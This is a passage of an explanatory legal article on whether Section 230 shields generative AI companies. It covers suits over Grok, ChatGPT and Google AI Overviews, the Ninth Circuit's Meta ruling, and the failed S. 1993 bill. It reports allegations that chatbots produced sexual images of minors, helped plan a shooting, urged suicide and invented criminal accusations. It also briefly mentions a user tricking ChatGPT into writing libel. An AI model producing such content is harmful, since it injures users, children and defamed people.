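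That is one possible explanation, but a company may have other reasons not to invoke Section 230. It may be able to win on ordinary defamation law, as the defendant did in *Walters*. Arguing that a chatbot's words come from someone else is also in tension with claiming them as the company's own protected speech. And a company that expects to be sued often may not want to risk an unfavorable precedent in a case with damaging facts, such as a child's death. Omitting an argument does not concede it, so cases like *Starbuck* and *Garcia* are weak evidence of what Section 230 means.

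No complaint, brief or opinion quoting Gorsuch's line about poetry and polemics has turned up, though that does not prove there is none.

### Suits that could test the law

The suits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, may raise the question more directly. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identified the case as a possible test of Section 230. In November, two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, alleging that xAI had designed Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

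Some of the early disputes have been about procedure. A New York judge refused to delay moving one woman's suit to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). xAI wants to move a proposed class action from San José to Texas too (KQED, *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*). In July a federal judge in California let a group of women sue xAI anonymously (Kim, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, 2026).

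If xAI does rely on Section 230, it will have a stronger argument about prompts than Google has against Starbuck. A user who uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude version has supplied the harmful idea, though not made the picture, whereas nobody asked Google's AI to invent a crime. If the allegation about "spicy mode" is true, the feature would look more like the menus for which Roommates.com lost protection than like that site's blank text box.

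OpenAI faces suits over suicide and violence. The parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025. An article in Brown Political Review, a student magazine, suggested that the case might produce the first significant ruling on AI companies' liability for harm to their users. In Florida, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow also disputes a free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

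The harm in these suits comes partly from how the chatbot responded over many exchanges, and it may be hard to trace to any one sentence. That makes the comparison with a search extract less useful to the company. It also lets plaintiffs argue that they are suing over a badly designed product rather than published words.

A suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, more directly raises the unsettled question of summaries. The company says that Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. Under the test proposed in an opinion article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, Wolf River would need to show that the accusation had not appeared anywhere before Google's AI published it.

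A Munich court held in 2026 that Google's AI Overviews are the company's own content. The court declined to treat an AI summary as a list of search results. The decision rests on German law, which has no equivalent of Section 230's wording, so it carries no authority in the United States.

### A defence, not an immunity from suit

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 provides a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. An immunity would entitle a company to avoid trial. Because a defence entitles it only to win in the end, an appeal after the trial can correct any mistake. Even an AI company with a good argument under Section 230 may therefore now have to wait years for an appeals court to hear it.

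The case arose from thousands of suits in which states, school districts and families alleged that Facebook and Instagram were addictive and unsafe for children. It did not involve generative AI. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but let others continue. Meta appealed at once. A party must normally wait for the final judgment, but courts make an exception for a few rulings that are conclusive, separate from the merits and impossible to review effectively afterwards. Meta argued that the denial of Section 230 protection was such a ruling, because a trial would destroy the right it was claiming.

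Meta relied mainly on paragraph (e)(3), which says that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that if the second phrase already protects companies from liability, the first must protect them from being sued. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the panel, answered that the paragraph only sets out which state laws Section 230 overrides. She reasoned that the first phrase might cover suits seeking a court order instead of damages, or Congress might have repeated itself to be safe. She also pointed to other statutes that expressly grant immunity "from suit" and noted that the Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

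The Ninth Circuit panel also found that Meta failed the other two conditions. The trial judge's ruling was not conclusive, because she had said she might revisit the question. The defence is also tied to the merits, because a court cannot apply Section 230 without examining what each plaintiff says the company did wrong.

The digital rights group EFF objects that the panel passed over the most important sentence in the Ninth Circuit's own *Roommates.com* decision. There the enlarged court wrote that Section 230 must protect websites not only from ultimate liability but also "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". EFF expects services, especially small ones, to remove lawful posts to avoid the expense. Mike Masnick argues similarly in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that early dismissal is the law's real benefit,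 and that an immediate appeal makes that benefit reliable when a trial judge gets the law wrong.

The critics are right that the panel should have dealt with that sentence. The panel did say that the court's earlier references to immunity from suit were loose and not binding, since none of those cases had decided when a company may appeal. *Roommates.com* had not decided that question either, so its sentence is good evidence of the law's purpose but does not settle the procedural point. The privacy group EPIC, which supported the plaintiffs, stresses that parties could drag out a case indefinitely if they could appeal each ruling as it came.

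In practice, the change affects an AI company sued in a federal court in the western states after it loses a motion to dismiss. The company can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, as Meta once did without success. Otherwise it must go through discovery, in which each side hands over evidence, and possibly a trial. Plaintiffs would probably ask for records of how the company trained its model, what it told the people who graded the model's answers, and what it knew about false answers. The company would have to produce those records before any appeals court could decide whether Section 230 should have ended the case.

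The ruling matters more because of *Bouck*, in which Seeborg treated Meta's contribution to the ads as a factual dispute, which a judge usually can't resolve at the start. A plaintiff who plausibly alleges that a model wrote the harmful words may therefore survive a motion to dismiss, and the company can't immediately appeal. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at the motion-to-dismiss stage in recent generative AI cases.

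Courts can still dismiss a suit early when the content clearly came from someone else. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over scam apps in Google's app store, though the plaintiffs may amend it (Law360, *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). In October the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a Canadian news site's suit over its cancelled Facebook account (Law360, *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*).

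## The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

On 14 June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), which would have removed Section 230 as a defense in most lawsuits over generative AI. The bill never left committee and lapsed in January 2025. Writers on both sides of the debate over existing law have still used it as evidence of what that law means.

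### What the bill would have changed

U.S. Congress' *S. 1993* (2023) would add two paragraphs to Section 230. Under the first, (e)(6), nothing in the section, with one exception, would limit a civil claim or criminal charge against a service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The second, (f)(5), would define generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

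For claims involving generative AI, the bill would leave services only (c)(2)(A), which protects them when they remove or restrict objectionable material in good faith. They would lose the rest of Section 230, most importantly the rule in (c)(1) against treating them as the publisher of third-party content. They would also lose (e)(3), which overrides inconsistent state law, so state legislatures could write their own rules. State prosecutors would benefit, but federal prosecutors would not, because Section 230 has never limited federal criminal law.

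The bill would only have removed a defence. It created no new right to sue, although its sponsors advertised it as empowering people harmed by AI to do so. Plaintiffs would still have had to prove defamation, negligence or some other wrong. Mark Walters would have lost his case against OpenAI even under the bill, because the court decided it on defamation law.

### The link to Gorsuch's remark

The bill appeared less than four months after Gorsuch spoke and four weeks after the Court declined to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez*. The sponsors did not claim a connection to his remark, though the timing suggests one. Neither the bill's text nor the floor debate that December, printed in the Congressional Record (2023), mentions Gorsuch. The press release, Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), does not mention him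 either and instead cites deepfakes and a hearing on AI that the two senators had held in May.

Early commentators did not connect the bill to Gorsuch's remark. Neither Axios' *First look* (2023), the first report on the bill, nor the law firm Proskauer's analysis mentions it. Opponents of the bill also left Gorsuch out of their letter to Senate leaders (R Street Institute's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter December 11 2023* (2023)), although they cited articles by Miers and Perault that discuss him.

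The sponsors did know *Gonzalez* well. Fifteen days after the argument, their Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing, which Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing* (2023) presented as a follow-up to the case. One witness was Eric Schnapper, the lawyer whose argument Gorsuch had been restating. Schnapper (2023), in *Platform Accountability*, told the senators that Section 230 does not protect a company that has even a partial role in creating harmful material. On that view, the maker of a chatbot that invents a libel would be unprotected even without the bill. This history makes *Gonzalez* part of the bill's background, but it does not show that Gorsuch's remark prompted the bill. The sponsors have not said that S. 1993 was an attempt to enact his view, so describing it that way is an inference.

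### A misspelled accusation

The bill also sets a different test from the one Gorsuch described. He focused on whether a service had gone beyond sorting other people's content and generated some of its own, while S. 1993 would have removed immunity whenever generative AI was involved.

Suppose a user of a neighbourhood forum falsely writes that the builder Tom Hale keeps his "custmers' deposits". The forum's AI writing assistant adds the missing letter, the user posts the sentence, and Hale sues the forum. Under existing law the forum should win, because the user made the accusation and the spelling correction neither contributes to what makes it defamatory nor amounts to generating a polemic.

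Under S. 1993, Hale could reply that the forum provided generative AI and that the user applied it to this sentence. The assistant would meet the definition because it can write new text, even though it wrote almost none here. The forum could answer that Hale is suing over the publication of the accusation, and that the spelling is irrelevant to that claim. But "involves" is a broad word, and I think Hale would have the stronger argument. If the forum had used a spellchecker that looks words up in a dictionary, Section 230 would still protect it, even though the post would be identical.

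The two approaches agree about a chatbot that makes up a story of arson, since neither would protect its owner. They differ again over an accurate AI summary of someone else's post. Gorsuch's reading leaves room to call the summary digesting, and so to protect it, whereas S. 1993 would have removed protection whether or not the summary added anything. The bill also would not have applied to a website that uses a simple template, with no AI, to insert people's names into a ready-made accusation. Such a website creates content by neutral rules, which is the possibility Gorsuch raised against the neutral tools test.

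### Clarifying the law or changing it

In their press release, the sponsors wrote that the bill would "clarify" that Section 230 does not apply to claims based on generative AI, which implies that it already doesn't. But in the same release they wrote that the bill "strips immunity from AI companies", and its official title begins "To waive immunity". Both phrases imply that the immunity currently exists.

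Hawley's office continued to use both descriptions. *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023) used the word "clarify" again. A few weeks later, *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed* referred to a government deal that "currently shields" AI companies. On the Senate floor, Hawley said that he had asked every company witness before the Judiciary Committee that year whether Section 230 covered their AI, and "They all said no." Minutes later, he told senators that parents could do nothing in court if a chatbot had urged their child to commit suicide.

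Later cases don't fit either statement neatly. A judge let most of a mother's claims against Character.AI proceed in *Garcia*, where the company reportedly did not raise Section 230. Meta did rely on the law to defend its AI advertising tools in *Bouck*, despite what Hawley's witnesses had told him in 2023.

Critics drew the opposite lesson from the bill. A Techdirt article, which the legal news site Above the Law reprinted as *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, questioned, much as Reason did, why the senators needed a bill if Section 230 already excluded AI companies. But besides settling any doubt about AI output, the bill would have changed how Section 230 applies to hosting and moderation, which the law plainly protects now. It would therefore have had a substantial effect even if all chatbot output is already unprotected.

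The bill adds very little to the argument that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated work, though Axios reported that it "bolsters the argument." Congress wrote the relevant words of Section 230 in 1996, when neither sponsor was a senator, and never voted on S. 1993. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court warned against using a later, failed proposal to interpret a statute. Legislators may drop a bill because they dislike it, run out of time, or think existing law already does what it proposes.

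### The objections to its breadth

The fullest criticism came in the letter of 11 December 2023 to the Senate's majority and minority leaders, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, led the coalition that signed it, which ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk* lists three more signers, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression.

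The coalition objected first to the definition, which depends on what a system can do rather than what it did in a given case. It would cover autocomplete, autocorrect and perhaps grammar checkers, as well as GPT-4 when a platform used it only to label posts for removal. The signers also objected that the AI need not have contributed to what made the content unlawful. In their example, a musician writes libellous lyrics and uses an AI production tool to make the song. The tool's provider could lose protection even if the tool had not synthesized the vocals, because it was capable of doing so.

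These objections are sound, and the one about moderation may be the most serious. A user who sues over a deleted post usually loses early under (c)(1). If the platform had used generative AI to review the post, S. 1993 would have left it with only (c)(2)(A), which requires good faith. Good faith is a question of fact, so the platform might have to hand over evidence before a judge could dismiss the suit. The signers also wondered how anyone would show that an AI acted in good faith. The bill would have undone the result in *Ryan v. X Corp.*, the 2024 ruling on AI moderation.

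The letter's example about state law was a Texas bill introduced in March 2023 that would have made online services liable for letting residents see information that helps them obtain abortions. Section 230 would have blocked such a law. The coalition argued that under S. 1993, Texas could have enforced it against any service that offered generative AI tools or used them for moderation.

The critics overstated their case in places. The coalition warned that websites would become liable for "virtually all content posted to them", but (e)(6) applies only where the conduct behind the particular claim involves the service's own AI. Posts that did not involve that AI should have stayed protected, although, as the signers pointed out, a platform often can't tell whether a user pasted in text from its own chatbot. R Street went further in *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy*,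 claiming that Google would be liable for tax fraud if Gemini tidied up a false return, even if Google did not know the figures were wrong. But losing Section 230 immunity would not by itself make Google guilty of an offence. Section 230 has never barred federal tax prosecutions, and prosecutors would still have had to prove intent under the bill.

The coalition also argues that, because (e)(6) covers only providers, a user who tricked ChatGPT into writing a libel and then reposted it might keep the protection that OpenAI had lost. Whether the user has that protection under present law is unsettled, because a user who engineered the libel is arguably responsible for it "in part", and Section 230 would then not apply.

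Hawley answered the critics in general terms and did not address spellcheckers or moderation. He called S. 1993 a simple bill that contained no regulation and only put technology companies on the same footing as any other company, such as a maker of baby powder. Of the parents who would sue, he said, "They may win; they may not." His examples of harm from AI were mostly about what the systems had produced: Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling a married journalist that he was not in love, another chatbot asking a man who later killed himself why he hadn't done it sooner, and fake images of children. A bill limited to content that a company's own AI had composed would have covered all of these and been much closer to Gorsuch's distinction. Proskauer suggested that the drafters may not have intended the bill's wider reach, since their press release referred to "AI companies" while the text extends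 to any interactive computer service.

### How the bill failed

The Senate had referred S. 1993 to its Commerce Committee, which had held no hearing on it when Hawley tried to bypass the committee on 13 December 2023. He asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, objected. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* says its writer had heard beforehand that no Democrats were interested in opposing the bill.

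Cruz complained that the committee had not debated the bill or taken testimony on its effects. He also worried about competition with China, saying that investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI startups that year, over 14 times the figure for Chinese AI companies. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but wanted to withdraw its protection only from companies that censor speech. Hawley reminded him that he had once favoured letting people sue technology companies. Cruz replied that he still liked using liability to change companies' behaviour, but that "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on AI was not prudent. He did not say whether he thought Section 230 already covered AI output.

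The bill made no further progress. *US S1993*, an entry on the legislative tracking service BillTrack50, records it as dead on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended.

### Later proposals

Hawley's later bill, the GUARD Act, would make it a crime to target minors with AI companions, according to a supporter his office quoted in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so prosecutors could enforce such a ban regardless of how the courts eventually classify a chatbot's words.

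The Judiciary Committee has considered Hawley's chatbot bill, which had 19 co-sponsors, 13 of them Democrats, when the Miami Herald reported on it. A separate bill from Cruz had three co-sponsors. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, objects to bills that require age checks. At the committee's session, Senator Dick Durbin complained that technology companies keep stopping such measures on the Senate floor.

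Some campaigners now worry less about Section 230 than about a new immunity for AI companies. In February 2026 a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Senate not to override state AI laws, arguing that broad federal preemption would recreate the effects of Section 230 "at a far larger scale". S. 1993 would have let state law apply to AI companies where Section 230 blocked it, while preemption could block state law without amending Section 230. The group's president, former congressman Brad Carson, gave senators a similar warning at a Commerce Committee hearing on 30 years of Section 230, as Hendrix reported. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told the same hearing that it "makes no sense" to call every reform of the law catastrophic.
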